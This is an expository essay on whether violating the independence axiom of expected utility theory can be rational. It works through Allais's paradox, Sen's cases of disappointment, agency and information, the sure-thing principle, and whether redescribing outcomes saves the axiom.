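# Can it be rational to violate the independence axiom? Sen's cases, money pumps and artificial agents

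## What the independence axiom says and what follows from it

The independence axiom is a principle of decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose when it is uncertain what its choices will bring about. If an agent prefers gamble A to gamble B, the axiom requires it to prefer a mixture of A and a third gamble, C, to a mixture of B and C in the same proportion. Together with three other axioms, independence gives expected utility theory, on which a rational agent ranks gambles by the probability-weighted average of the utilities of their outcomes. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern derived the theory from axioms in the 1940s, and it is still the standard account of rational choice under risk. It has had critics from the start, and most of them have objected to independence.

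The French economist Maurice Allais argued in 1952 that a prudent and perfectly rational person could break the axiom. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen later offered other kinds of cases, in which the reason for breaking it is the agent's psychology, who makes the choice, or what the agent knows. Defenders of the axiom reply either that such cases describe the outcomes incompletely or that a clever trader could get anyone who violates the axiom to pay for something they could have had for free. Much of this dispute depends on exactly what the axiom requires.

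### Lotteries and the four axioms

A lottery is a set of outcomes with a probability for each. A sure outcome is a lottery in which that outcome has probability 1. The mixture pX + (1 − p)Z gives lottery X with probability p and lottery Z otherwise. When two mixtures contain the same Z with the same probability, Z is their common part.

Gustafsson (2020), in *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Axiom of Expected Utility Theory*, introduces the idea with a coin toss that decides between a trip to Freedonia and a trip to Sylvania. A rival prospect is the same, except that the Freedonia trip comes with some extra travel money. Anyone who would rather have the money should prefer the rival prospect, since the Sylvania trip is the same in both and so makes no difference.

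A mixture of lotteries is a gamble in stages, but the theory treats it as a one-step lottery. For example, a one-half chance of a ticket that wins half the time becomes a one-quarter chance of winning. This step assumes reduction, the principle that a gamble in stages is worth exactly as much as the one-step lottery with the same final outcomes and probabilities. Mongin (2019) warns in *The Allais paradox* that reduction requires agents to treat different gambles as the same, which they may be unable or unwilling to do. Most of the literature accepts reduction without comment, but some replies to the axiom's defenders begin by denying it.

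X ≽ Y means that the agent likes X at least as much as Y, X ≻ Y means that it strictly prefers X to Y, and X ∼ Y means that it is indifferent between them. The axioms are as follows.

1. Completeness: for any lotteries X and Y, X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X. The agent can compare any two lotteries.
2. Transitivity: if X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z. The comparisons never run in a circle.
3. Continuity: if X ≻ Y and Y ≻ Z, there are probabilities p and q, strictly between 0 and 1, such that pX + (1 − p)Z ≻ Y and Y ≻ qX + (1 − q)Z. Nothing is so good or so bad that a small enough chance of it outweighs everything else.
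4. Independence: if X ≻ Y, then pX + (1 − p)Z ≻ pY + (1 − p)Z, for every lottery Z and every p strictly between 0 and 1.

Other authors state independence for "at least as good as" or for indifference, and some state it as an "if and only if" condition. These versions differ in strength on their own, but they are equivalent given suitable ordering and continuity conditions.

Independence is not the only contested axiom on the list. Many people doubt completeness, since an agent may have no view on how to rank two very different goods. Continuity sounds wrong to anyone who would refuse any chance of death, however small, for ten dollars. (The same people, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* observes, would cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill.)

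What von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem establishes is an equivalence. An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a function u, assigning a number to each outcome, such that

X ≽ Y exactly when Σ pᵢu(xᵢ) ≥ Σ qᵢu(xᵢ),

where pᵢ and qᵢ are the probabilities that X and Y give to outcome xᵢ. The function is unique except for its zero point and its unit, much like a temperature scale: if u works, so does au + b for any positive a. The theorem runs from preferences to numbers. Nobody has to assume that the agent carries a quantity called utility around in its head, or that it ever calculates an average. It is enough that its preferences have the right pattern.

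### Why preference becomes linear in probabilities

A holiday example from the same encyclopedia entry illustrates the role of independence. Someone prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. Given the axioms, this person must find some gamble between Cardiff and Amsterdam exactly as good as Bangkok for certain. If that gamble gives a 3/4 chance of Cardiff, and we set the utility of Cardiff at 1 and that of Amsterdam at 0, then the utility of Bangkok is 3/4.

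Now take a lottery with a 20% chance of Cardiff, 40% of Bangkok and 40% of Amsterdam. Independence lets us replace Bangkok with the Cardiff-or-Amsterdam gamble that the traveller finds equally good, keeping the remaining 60% as the common part. Reduction then lets us add up the chances of Cardiff, which come to 0.20 + 0.40 × 0.75 = 0.50. The whole lottery is therefore as good as an even chance of Cardiff or Amsterdam, and its expected utility is also 0.50.

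The same procedure turns any lottery over the three cities into a simple gamble between the best and the worst. Independence also implies that the better of two such gambles is the one with the higher chance of Cardiff. So the traveller ranks all lotteries by Σ pᵢu(xᵢ), which is linear in the probabilities. Moving one percentage point of probability from outcome a to outcome b changes the value of a lottery by 0.01 × (u(b) − u(a)), whatever else the lottery contains.

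Without independence, an agent with complete and transitive preferences still ranks its lotteries from best to worst, and for any finite set of options we can assign numbers that match the ranking. But these numbers show only the order of the options, so their averages are meaningless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares a pair of options numbered 2 and 4 with a pair numbered 0 and 5. At even odds, the averages are 3 and 2.5. Raising the 5 to 10 keeps the order of all four options but changes the averages to 3 and 5, which reverses the comparison.

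Such an agent need not be erratic. It may, for instance, give bad outcomes more weight than their probabilities alone would. In *The Invention of the Independence Condition for Preferences*, Fishburn and Wakker (1995) mention families of theories that keep part of the axiom. One family requires it only among lotteries that the agent finds equally good, and another only among lotteries that put the possible results in the same order. For all these agents, a point of probability may be worth different amounts in different lotteries.

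### Where the axiom came from

Von Neumann and Morgenstern never stated the independence axiom, though it is now central to expected utility theory. As Fishburn and Wakker reconstruct it, von Neumann and Morgenstern mixed whole classes of equally good lotteries, where a modern author would mix single lotteries. To do this, they had to assume that replacing a lottery in a mixture with an equally good one leaves the mixture equally good. This assumption, implicit in their notation, is the independence axiom for indifference. Norman Dalkey noticed the hidden assumption in 1949, to little effect. Jacob Marschak and John Nash published the first explicit statements of the axiom in 1950, in the same issue of *Econometrica*, and neither presented it as new.

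Several later authors wrongly credited the axiom to Paul Samuelson, who in fact resisted it until that year, when the statistician Leonard Savage persuaded him with a betting argument related to the money pump. Samuelson then found a reason he liked better, which von Neumann and Morgenstern had already mentioned briefly: the alternatives in a lottery are "mutually exclusive, so that no possibility of complementarity and the like exists."

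The most intuitive argument for the axiom is still that the prizes in a lottery, unlike the goods in a basket, are never received together. A left shoe is worth more to someone who has the right one, so the value of a basket need not be the sum of the values of the goods in it. If a lottery yields X, though, it does not yield Z, so Z should not affect what X is worth. This is a good argument about prizes, but it leaves open whether an agent may care, before the draw, about the overall shape of the risk it is taking on, which is the question Allais raised.

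### Allais's choices

Allais's example has four gambles. The table gives the prize for each slice of probability, in millions. (Later authors use dollars; Allais's own prizes were 100 million and 500 million francs.)

| | 1% | 10% | 89% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gamble 2 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Gamble 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Gamble 4 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

Many people choose a sure million over Gamble 2 because they don't think a 10% chance of five million is worth a 1% risk of losing the million. Many of the same people choose Gamble 4, a 10% chance of five million, over Gamble 3, an 11% chance of one million. They will probably win nothing either way, and five million is a lot more than one.

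Suppose some utility function u lay behind these preferences. Choosing Gamble 1 over Gamble 2 would mean

u(1) > 0.10u(5) + 0.89u(1) + 0.01u(0).

Subtract 0.89u(1) from both sides:

0.11u(1) > 0.10u(5) + 0.01u(0).

Choosing Gamble 4 over Gamble 3 would mean

0.10u(5) + 0.90u(0) > 0.11u(1) + 0.89u(0).

Subtract 0.89u(0) from both sides:

0.10u(5) + 0.01u(0) > 0.11u(1).

Both choices therefore depend on the same comparison, between 0.11u(1) and 0.10u(5) + 0.01u(0), but people with the common preferences rank the two quantities in opposite ways. Under expected utility theory, anyone who prefers Gamble 1 must also prefer Gamble 3. The derivation assumes nothing about the shape of u, so no utility function fits the common pattern. Economists model ordinary risk aversion with a utility function in which extra money adds less and less utility, so risk aversion of this kind can't explain the pattern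 either.

Let L be a lottery that pays five million with probability 10/11 and nothing with probability 1/11. Gamble 1 combines an 11% chance of a million with an 89% chance of a million. Gamble 2 combines an 11% chance of L with the same 89% chance of a million. Gambles 3 and 4 are the same as 1 and 2, respectively, except that the 89% chance is of getting nothing. Both pairs therefore offer a choice between a sure million and L, mixed in the same proportion with a common outcome. Under independence, that common outcome should not affect the choice.

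Gustafsson points out that the strict form of independence given above applies only when the agent has a strict preference. If the agent prefers the sure million to L, taking Gamble 4 violates the axiom, and if it prefers L, taking Gamble 1 does. If it is indifferent between the two, neither choice violates the strict form, and the conflict arises only when other axioms are also assumed. Since the theorem requires all the axioms together, the pattern rules out expected utility in all three cases.

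### What Allais wanted to prove

Textbooks usually present these choices as a discovery about behaviour, and they have held up as evidence. In five experimental studies from 1968 to 1979 that Mongin reviews, between 27% and 61% of subjects violated the theory. But Allais's own question was about rationality. At a conference on risk in Paris in May 1952, hardly anyone was prepared to defend expected utility as a description of real people. Samuelson gave up its empirical validity outright and defended it as a norm. This delighted Allais, who said the whole problem was whether a rational man should behave according to the theory. On the fringes of the meeting, he put one or more choice problems to Savage, who was there to promote the theory, and Savage's answers violated it.

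The following year, Allais argued that rationality in the abstract requires only an ordering of the options, the use of objective probabilities where there are any, and respect for dominance, which means preferring a lottery that offers better chances of reaching every level of prize. Expected utility does not follow from these requirements. Its defenders might complain that this definition is as arbitrary as their own axioms, so Allais also looked at how people whom everybody counts as rational choose. He claimed that a very prudent person among them takes the sure million and then Gamble 4.

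Mongin separates two conclusions that Allais conflated. The weak one is that a rational person may depart from expected utility, and the strong one is that in some circumstances a rational person must. Allais's reasons, the appeal of certainty and the way chances within a lottery complement one another, support the weak conclusion fairly well and the strong one much less.

Another question is how to tell who is rational. Allais polled decision theorists and students from his own seminar, which drew some mockery. In 1974 Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky improved on this by showing subjects written arguments for both sides before a final choice. Of 29 subjects, 17 still chose as Allais would. But when other subjects graded the arguments before choosing, their grades tended to favour Allais, while their choices agreed with expected utility. On this evidence, reflection does not reliably push people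 in either direction.

### Two principles often confused with independence

Savage wanted a theory for cases where nobody supplies the probabilities. Instead of lotteries, he used acts, which assign an outcome to every possible state of the world. Under his counterpart of independence, the sure-thing principle, states in which two acts have the same outcome should not affect the choice between them. He illustrated it with a businessman who would buy a property if the Republican candidate wins the next election and would also buy it if the Democrat wins, and who should therefore buy it without waiting for the result.

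The sure-thing principle applies to Allais's table if we read the columns as 1, 10 and 89 numbered balls in an urn. Many writers read it this way and treat the sure-thing principle and independence as the same. Baccelli and Mongin (2021), in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, don't object to this but call the switch surreptitious, because a lottery attaches probabilities directly to outcomes and contains no states. Fishburn and Wakker work out when the difference matters. The two principles are equivalent (given the usual ordering and continuity conditions) if states have known probabilities, the agent cares only about how probable each outcome is and not which state brings it, and the acts are varied enough to produce every lottery. Otherwise the sure-thing principle is weaker. It guarantees that the value of an act is a sum with one term for each state,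 V₁(f₁) + … + Vₙ(fₙ), but the terms need not come from a single utility function multiplied by probabilities, so an agent for whom money matters more in wartime than in peace can satisfy it.

The sure-thing principle also has a famous counterexample, from Daniel Ellsberg. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". Within each pair, the two bets pay the same if the ball is yellow, so under the principle anyone who prefers red to black should also prefer "red or yellow" to "black or yellow".

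The other principle concerns menus. Choice theorists require that if someone picks y from a menu of x, y and z, they still pick y when z is removed. More generally, if B is part of A, and y belongs to B and is a choice from A, then y is a choice from B. This condition is called the contraction property, Sen's property α or the "independence of irrelevant alternatives", among other names. The last name invites confusion with the independence axiom. The chapter *A Million for Sure*, for example, concludes from Allais's choices that human decisions "are not independent of irrelevant alternatives."

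They may well not be, but Allais's example does not show it. The independence axiom is about what else a lottery might yield, while the menu condition is about what else is on offer. An agent that has a complete and transitive ranking of all lotteries, and always takes the highest one available, satisfies the menu condition. It can still violate the independence axiom by ranking Gamble 1 above Gamble 2 and Gamble 4 above Gamble 3. In an example of Sen's that Baccelli and Mongin discuss, a polite guest violates the menu condition in a choice that involves no lotteries. The guest takes the middle-sized slice of cake when offered three, but takes the smallest when offered only the two smaller slices.

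### How to read a decision tree

Many arguments about independence spread a choice out over time, and decision theorists draw such choices as trees. A square marks a point where the agent chooses. A circle marks a point where chance decides, with a probability on each branch. Time runs from left to right, and the outcomes stand at the tips. Allais's gambles fit into a tree like this:

```
○──11%──□───── 1 million for certain
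│       └────○──10/11── 5 million
│            └──1/11─── nothing
└──89%── common part
```

The common part is a million in one version of the tree and nothing in the other. A plan specifies what to choose at every square the agent might reach, so each version has two plans: take the sure million, or take the gamble. The probability of each outcome under a plan is the product of the probabilities along the path to it. Planning to gamble therefore gives a chance of 0.11 × 10/11 = 0.10 of five million and 0.11 × 1/11 = 0.01 of nothing, plus the common part. This is Gamble 2 when the common part is a million and Gamble 4 when it is nothing.

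At the start of the tree, an agent with Allais's preferences prefers the plan to take the sure million if the common part is a million, and the plan to gamble if it is nothing. But if the agent reaches the square, the 89% branch has been ruled out, and the remaining options are the same in both versions. The money-pump argument depends on whether the agent may still take into account a branch that can no longer happen.

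### Two senses of "rational"

The two sides do not always mean the same thing by rationality. In one sense, an agent is rational if its preferences are consistent with each other, whatever they are. Most decision theory uses this sense, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents the axioms as consistency constraints. In the other sense, being rational means responding properly to reasons, so we can also ask whether the preferences themselves are defensible. Baccelli and Mongin call the first notion thin and the second thick. For the polite guest, the thin question is whether the two choices are consistent given the aim of being polite, and the thick question is whether politeness was called for at that table.

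Mongin places Allais closer to the thick sense. For Allais, a rational person applies general rules of conduct to particular choices and is ready to justify those choices. This is still a kind of consistency, but it is between a person's choices and the reasons behind them, so an observer who sees only the choices cannot check it.

The distinction matters because preferring Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 and Gamble 4 to Gamble 3, as in Allais's pattern, is not contradictory by itself. It conflicts with the agent's other preferences only if independence is already a standard of consistency. A defender who appeals to consistency must therefore argue that independence is such a standard, and the money pump is the best-known attempt. A critic who appeals to reasons must identify a consideration that a sensible agent could act on and that actually makes the worth of one part of a lottery depend on another.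 Sen set out to supply such considerations.

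## Sen's three kinds of reason for violating the axiom

*Rationality and uncertainty* (Sen 1985) discusses the independence axiom as part of a criticism that extends beyond expected utility theory to the two accounts of rational choice that then dominated economics and decision theory. An agent is rational on the first account if its choices are consistent with each other, and on the second if it always pursues its own interest. Sen thought both inadequate, and tested independence against cases where an agent seems to have a good reason to violate it. These reasons may be psychological, or they may concern agency (who or what brings an outcome about) or information. *Rationality and freedom* (Sen 2002) reprints the paper alongside later essays that develop the argument.

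Consistency is not enough for rationality. Suppose an agent with utility function u always picks the lottery with the lowest expected utility. Its choices satisfy all four axioms behind expected utility theory, because an agent that maximizes the expected value of −u would make the same choices. We can see that something has gone wrong only if we know what the agent wants.

The self-interest account leaves too much out. Osmani's *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* follows Sen in separating three assumptions in it: a person's welfare depends only on their own consumption and circumstances, their only goal is their own welfare, and their choices serve only their own goals. Economists such as Gary Becker have dropped the first assumption by letting a person's welfare also depend on how others fare. Sen calls this sympathy, and a sympathetic person may still be maximising their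 own welfare. But people also act on commitments, doing something because they think they ought to, whether or not they benefit.

Sen treats rationality as the discipline of subjecting one's choices, aims and values to "reasoned scrutiny". This thick sense of rationality leaves open whether an agent that has examined its reasons will obey independence. The examples below are adapted from Sen's line of argument, and their details and figures are invented.

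### A letter that does not come

Someone has to arrange the evening in the morning, and can either stay at home (H) or see friends (F). There is a 10% chance that a letter will be waiting on the doormat, in which case dealing with it will take up the evening. In one version of the story, the letter would announce a large prize (P). In another, it would be a court summons (C). If no prize has come, this person expects to feel flat and would rather stay at home. If no summons has come, they expect to feel relieved and would rather see friends. Their preferences are therefore

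0.9H + 0.1P ≻ 0.9F + 0.1P

0.9F + 0.1C ≻ 0.9H + 0.1C.

Each line has the same common part on both sides, so under independence that part should make no difference. The second line breaks the axiom if the person prefers H to F, and the first line breaks it if they prefer F to H. Indifference between H and F also breaks it, because the version of the axiom for indifference would then require indifference in both lines. In terms of utility, the first line requires u(H) > u(F) and the second requires the opposite.

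Letting the value of an evening vary with the state of the world doesn't help either. Bhattacharyya, Pattanaik and Xu (2009), in *Choice, internal consistency, and rationality*, mention a consumer who chooses cold salad in hot weather and hot soup in cold weather. Such a consumer doesn't violate the sure-thing principle. But in Sen's case, the person stays in or goes out in the same state, "no letter", in both versions. Even if evenings have a special value in that state, H must rank above F in both versions or below it in both.

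The example challenges the argument, which Samuelson found persuasive, that the prizes in a lottery can't complement each other because nobody receives them together. Nobody receives both the prize and the free evening, but the hope of the prize comes before the evening and affects what the evening is like. The fear of the summons does the same. So there is a kind of complementarity between an actual outcome and the expectation of another.

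This also limits the example's force as an objection to independence in general. An evening with friends after a disappointment is a different experience from an evening with friends after a scare. If we count them as different outcomes, and do the same for evenings at home, there are four outcomes instead of two. The person prefers H to F when disappointed and F to H when relieved, and a single utility function can represent both preferences. Independence fails if outcomes are described only by where the person spends the evening, but it need not fail if the descriptions include the person's mood. Whether defenders of independence may redescribe outcomes in this way is a separate dispute.

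The person's plans are also consistent over time. In the morning they intend to stay at home if no prize comes, and in the evening, feeling as flat as they expected, they still want to. In Allais's decision tree, the agent faces the same options at the square whatever the common part was. Here the person's mood at the square depends on the common part, so a trader has no change of mind to exploit.

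Sen's "reasoned scrutiny" applies to the mood as well. It may be silly to let missing a prize one had a 10% chance of winning spoil an evening. Osmani describes Sen's idea of a meta-ranking, which ranks the preferences a person might have. Someone could well rank the preferences of a less easily disappointed person above their own, which would give them a reason to work on their temperament. But tonight they still have the disappointment to plan around, and it would be odd to call the plan irrational because the feeling is regrettable.

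Disappointment might also explain Allais's choices, since winning nothing hurts more when the chooser could have had a million for certain. A reader commenting on *On The Independence Axiom*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, suggested testing this by running Allais's choices for something that the chooser values but will never find out about, such as money for a charity. The chooser could not be disappointed, so anyone who kept to Allais's pattern would be violating independence for some other reason. Another reader replied that they would keep to it. They would rather the charity could count on the million when that was on offer, but would go for the five million when the charity would probably get nothing anyway.

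The reader who proposed the test worried that answers might only reflect how quickly extra money loses its value for a charity. That could explain either choice alone, but not both together. Nobody in the exchange knew of such an experiment, and one person's forum reply is weak evidence about people in general. Still, the attitude in the reply is intelligible, and it doesn't depend on how the chooser feels afterwards. If it is rational, something other than hope or disappointment must make it so.

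### A doctor with one dose

A doctor in a remote clinic has two dying patients, both children, and a single dose of a medicine that would save either one. Let X be the outcome in which the doctor gives the dose to the first child, and Y the outcome in which the second child gets it. The doctor would rather toss a fair coin than pick, and so prefers the lottery M = ½X + ½Y to each outcome (M ≻ X and M ≻ Y).

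Expected utility theory can't represent this preference, because the expected utility of M is the average of u(X) and u(Y), and that average can't be higher than both.

The conflict with independence itself takes a few more steps. Mixing both sides of M ≻ X equally with Y gives

½M + ½Y ≻ ½X + ½Y = M.

The lottery on the left gives the first child a one-quarter chance of the medicine, so a draw weighted against that child is supposed to be better than the fair toss. By the same reasoning, M ≻ Y gives

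½M + ½X ≻ M,

and a draw that gives the first child a three-quarters chance is supposed to be better than the fair toss as well. Now let another coin decide which of the two unequal draws to use. Since both are better than M, independence and transitivity make this mixture better than M. But it gives each child an even chance, so by reduction it simply is M. The fair toss would have to be better than itself.

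This derivation uses no comparison between X and Y, which matters because the doctor may be unable to rank them. As Osmani explains, Sen thinks that some conflicts of value leave two options unranked even after all possible scrutiny. In such cases, Sen asks only that an agent choose a maximal option, one to which it prefers no other, rather than one at least as good as every other. But the doctor can't keep independence just by giving up completeness. If the doctor prefers the toss to both direct choices, and keeps transitivity and reduction, the doctor's preferences violate independence.

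The doctor also violates principles that Allais's chooser can satisfy. Some theories that allow Allais's choices keep a condition weaker than independence, called betweenness. It requires that if an agent is indifferent between two lotteries, any mixture of them is equally good. A doctor who is indifferent between X and Y but prefers their mixture M to both violates betweenness too.

Now suppose the first child has slightly better prospects, so that the doctor ranks X a little above Y but would still rather toss a coin. Choosing X guarantees the better of the two results, while M gives only an even chance of it. X therefore dominates M, and Allais held that rationality requires respecting dominance. If X and Y fully describe what can happen, Allais would have to call this doctor irrational.

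The natural conclusion is that the descriptions of X and Y leave out how the child who gets the dose is chosen. In both, the doctor decides which child will die. In M, the doctor leaves that to a coin toss. Once the outcomes include how the child was chosen, M is a mixture of "the first child gets the dose by chance" and "the second child gets the dose by chance", not of X and Y, so the derivation can't start.

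Sen's idea of commitment fits the doctor's unwillingness to choose between the children better than a feeling like guilt does, so this case seems to differ from mood cases such as disappointment. Even after taking a pill that guaranteed a clear conscience, the doctor might be just as unwilling to choose. Osmani grants that standard models can include commitments indirectly, by counting the satisfaction people get from keeping them. On Sen's view this is inadequate, since people often keep a commitment simply because they think they ought to. If that is the doctor's reason, a description of the outcome has to mention who decided, because a description of the doctor's feelings would leave that reason out.

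To find out what the doctor minds, suppose a colleague offers to make the choice. If the doctor would be as happy with that as with the coin, the reason is about agency, because the doctor doesn't want to be the one who chooses. If the doctor would insist on the coin because it gives each child a chance, the reason is fairness to the children, as in a well-known example by the economist Peter Diamond. That reason would apply even to someone who didn't mind choosing. Real doctors may well have both reasons.

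Neither reason is clearly good enough. Tossing the coin is a decision, and the doctor is answerable for it. Fumagalli (2021) concludes that arguments for allocating scarce life-saving resources by lottery justify doing so in fewer cases than their proponents think, and that decision-makers should typically give such resources directly to the people with the strongest claims. So if better prospects give the first child a stronger claim, a doctor who tosses a coin is avoiding a decision that is part of the job. This is a serious objection to tossing when the claims differ, but a much weaker one when they are equal. The example needs only equal claims, because a doctor who prefers the toss only when the claims are tied still violates independence.

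### A prize that carries information

Informational reasons are easiest to see in choices from menus, where no lottery is involved. Bhattacharyya and colleagues retell an example from Sen's 1993 article "Internal Consistency of Choice". A man and a woman have known each other for a few hours. He invites her to have coffee with him, and she accepts instead of going home. He then mentions that they could also smoke marijuana together, and she decides to go home because she has learned something about him from the new option.

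An older example, published by Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa in 1957, works the same way. A customer in an unfamiliar restaurant orders fish rather than steak. The waiter then says that frog's legs and fried snails are also available, and the customer switches to steak. In this customer's experience, only good restaurants serve snails, and only good restaurants can be trusted to cook steak well.

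We can turn the restaurant example into a test of independence by having the restaurant raffle its meals. A steak ticket has a one-half chance of winning steak, and a fish ticket has the same chance of winning fish. Otherwise, both tickets win the same consolation dish, which is fried snails in one raffle and toast in another. Suppose a good steak is worth 10 to the entrant, a bad steak is worth nothing, and fish is worth 6 whichever kitchen cooks it. The entrant thinks a kitchen that serves snails has a 90% chance of producing a good steak, and one that serves toast has a 40% chance. Steak is then worth 9 on average in the snail raffle and 4 in the toast raffle. The steak ticket is therefore better than the fish ticket by ½ × (9 − 6) = 1.5 in the snail raffle and worse by ½ × (6 − 4) = 1 in the toast raffle.

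The entrant calculated expected utilities throughout, so this can't be a violation of independence, even though the common part appears to have reversed the preference, just as it did with the letter. "Steak" stood for a different gamble in each raffle, a 90% chance of a good one in the first and a 40% chance in the second. Gustafsson defines a final outcome as one that involves no further risk or uncertainty, and a steak from an unknown kitchen doesn't meet that definition. When we write out the chances of a good steak and a bad one, the non-common parts of the steak tickets differ, so independence doesn't require the entrant to treat them alike.

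This example is the weakest challenge to the axiom so far, because a defender only has to describe the food accurately and doesn't have to add moods or acts of choice to the outcomes. Bhattacharyya and colleagues observe that the customer in the original story chooses by the quality of the steak, which we can state without mentioning the menu. The menu is only evidence of that quality, so a customer who already knew how good the kitchen was would have no reason to switch.

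The example is more troublesome for anyone who wants to detect violations by watching what people choose. An observer who recorded only which tickets the entrant picked would conclude that the entrant violated independence, even though the entrant obeys it. To avoid this mistake, the observer would have to know what the entrant believes about restaurants and snails.

Information can also matter to an agent for its own sake. Some people would rather not know certain things and will turn down free information about them. These preferences are harder to explain away, because the people who hold them object to being given the missing facts.

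### Judging consistency without knowing the aims

In his 1993 article, Sen generalized such doubts, claiming that a set of choices is neither consistent nor inconsistent on its own. To judge its consistency, we have to refer to something outside the choices, such as the chooser's aims or values. The claim also covers the independence axiom and the sure-thing principle, which Sen has elsewhere listed among the conditions of internal consistency that theorists rely on.

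The article's best-known example is about good manners. A fruit tray with several pears and one apple comes round at a party. A guest who prefers apples takes a pear, because it would be rude to take the last apple. If there had been two apples, the guest would have taken one. Like the guest with the slices of cake, this guest violates the menu condition. The guest is still maximising something each time, but the ordering changes with the menu. In a passage that Osmani quotes, Sen insists that "for each menu there is a clear and cogent ordering".

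Unlike the restaurant customer, the guest already knows everything relevant about the fruit. Bhattacharyya and colleagues trace the difference to the guest's criterion, "don't take the only fruit of its kind", which can't be stated without referring to the menu.

They find the same feature in another example from Luce and Raiffa, in which an arbitrator settles a dispute between two parties. The arbitrator looks at how far each party falls short of the most it could have got. If some settlements become unavailable, the old settlement may give one party the most it can still get, while the other falls as far short as before. The arbitrator then moves to a settlement that leaves both somewhat disappointed, although the old one is still available. This choice also violates the menu condition, but it is hard to call unreasonable.

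None of this yet counts against independence, because a menu is not a lottery. But a small change turns the party into a lottery case. Suppose that there is again only one apple, and that the host offers to draw lots to decide whether the guest gets the apple or a pear. Let A be taking the last apple and B taking a pear. The guest prefers B to A, for the sake of politeness. The guest may nevertheless prefer the draw to B, since it offers an even chance of an apple that nobody could call greedy. If the draw is the lottery ½A + ½B, independence forbids this. With B as the common part, B ≻ A implies

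½B + ½B ≻ ½A + ½B,

and the left side is just B. So the guest ought to prefer taking a pear to the draw. This is the doctor's problem again with almost nothing at stake, which makes it harder to put the preference down to anguish.

The guest and the doctor both distinguish between bringing something about and having it happen. Sen developed this distinction in a 1997 article, "Maximization and the Act of Choice". In Osmani's summary, a culmination outcome is what the agent ends up with, such as an apple. A comprehensive outcome also includes the process that led to it, such as an apple the guest took or an apple the guest received in a draw. Sen still thinks rational people should maximise, but according to a ranking of comprehensive outcomes, because they may care about the process too.

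That conclusion helps defenders of independence. If the guest ranks comprehensive outcomes, the draw is a mixture of an apple from the host and a pear from the host. It doesn't contain the outcome A, so preferring it to B doesn't violate independence. Sen's own distinction thus removes the conflict in both the guest's case and the doctor's. These cases show that independence is unreasonable as a condition on culmination outcomes, but they give us no reason to reject it for comprehensive ones.

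This response has a drawback, as Bhattacharyya and colleagues show for menus. They rebuild the standard theory so that the examples no longer violate its conditions. They replace each option x with the pair (x, A), which means choosing x from the menu A. They then specify when (x, A) and (x, B) count as the same choice. In the guest's case, taking an apple from a tray of two is the same choice as taking one from a tray of three, but different from taking the last one.

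If (x, A) and (x, B) always count as the same, we get the standard theory, and the polite guest is inconsistent. If they never do, no option ever appears on two menus, so nobody can be inconsistent. To rule out some choices but allow the guest's, we must know which differences between menus matter to the guest. Bhattacharyya and colleagues therefore hold that their reformulation does not weaken Sen's argument, since it restores consistency only by drawing on the chooser's motives.

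A defender could object that von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms are conditions on preferences, which are distinct from the choices an observer can record. That is fair, so Sen's argument is strongest against theories that define preference as whatever a person chooses. But the argument still applies to independence, because stating the axiom for preferences over lotteries requires a list of outcomes. If the list has only one entry for "apple", we have already assumed that the guest doesn't care how the apple was obtained. We can't tell from the four axioms whether that assumption is right, and for this guest it is wrong.

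## Whether redescribing the outcomes rescues the axiom

Whether "apple" is one outcome or two depends on what the guest cares about, and the same is true of "nothing" in Allais's example. Someone who turns down a sure million for Gamble 2 and then wins nothing, which has a 1% chance of happening, knows that they could have been rich. Someone who wins nothing with Gamble 4 was probably going to win nothing anyway. According to the most common defence of independence, these are two different outcomes, and Allais's chooser seems to violate the axiom only because the table lists both as "nothing". Baccelli and Mongin trace this reply to Howard Raiffa, who described it in 1968 without endorsing it.

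### One changed cell

The reply changes a single cell of Allais's table (prizes in millions).

| | 1% | 10% | 89% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gamble 2 | **0, with disappointment** | 5 | 1 |
| Gamble 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Gamble 4 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

In the original table, Gambles 2 and 4 both contained an 11% chance of the lottery L, which pays five million with probability 10/11 and nothing otherwise. Under the new description, Gamble 4 still contains L, but Gamble 2 contains a worse lottery, L*, in which the loser is also disappointed. Allais's chooser prefers a sure million to L* and prefers L to a sure million. Independence allows both preferences because L and L* are different lotteries.

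A utility function can now fit both choices. Set u(0) = 0 and u(1) = 1, and let the changed cell be worth −d, where d measures how bad the disappointment is. Choosing Gamble 4 over Gamble 3 requires 0.10u(5) > 0.11, so u(5) must be above 1.1. Choosing Gamble 1 over Gamble 2 requires

1 > 0.89 + 0.10u(5) − 0.01d,

which simplifies to d > 10u(5) − 11.

If five million is worth 1.2 times as much to the chooser as one million, the disappointment must outweigh the value of winning one million. If five million is worth twice as much, the disappointment must be more than nine times as great as that value, because it has only a 1% chance of occurring. This defence therefore depends on how strongly people feel disappointment, and it is hard to believe that some choosers would feel it that strongly.

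### What the axiom still rules out

The usual objection to this defence is that it also excuses mistakes. Suppose someone picks Gambles 1 and 4 because they misread the table. If we list "nothing, from Gamble 2" as a separate outcome and give it a very low utility, their choices count as rational. Baccelli and Mongin recount Raiffa's complaint that under this approach "no longer is zero the same as zero". In 1975 Amos Tversky wrote that if outcomes can be interpreted without constraint, the theory is empty both as a description of behaviour and as a standard for it.

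The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz agrees that any behaviour can be made to fit expected utility theory, but adds, "This is as it should be." For any behaviour, we can imagine an agent whose only goal is to behave that way. Schwarz takes the utility function to represent everything the agent ultimately cares about, so we have no reason to expect it to depend only on money or other material goods.

This answers part of the complaint. The axiom still rules out Allais's choices if we already know that the chooser cares only about money, but not if we know nothing about the chooser's aims. This is close to what Sen said about consistency, so a defender who takes Schwarz's line has accepted much of Sen's argument.

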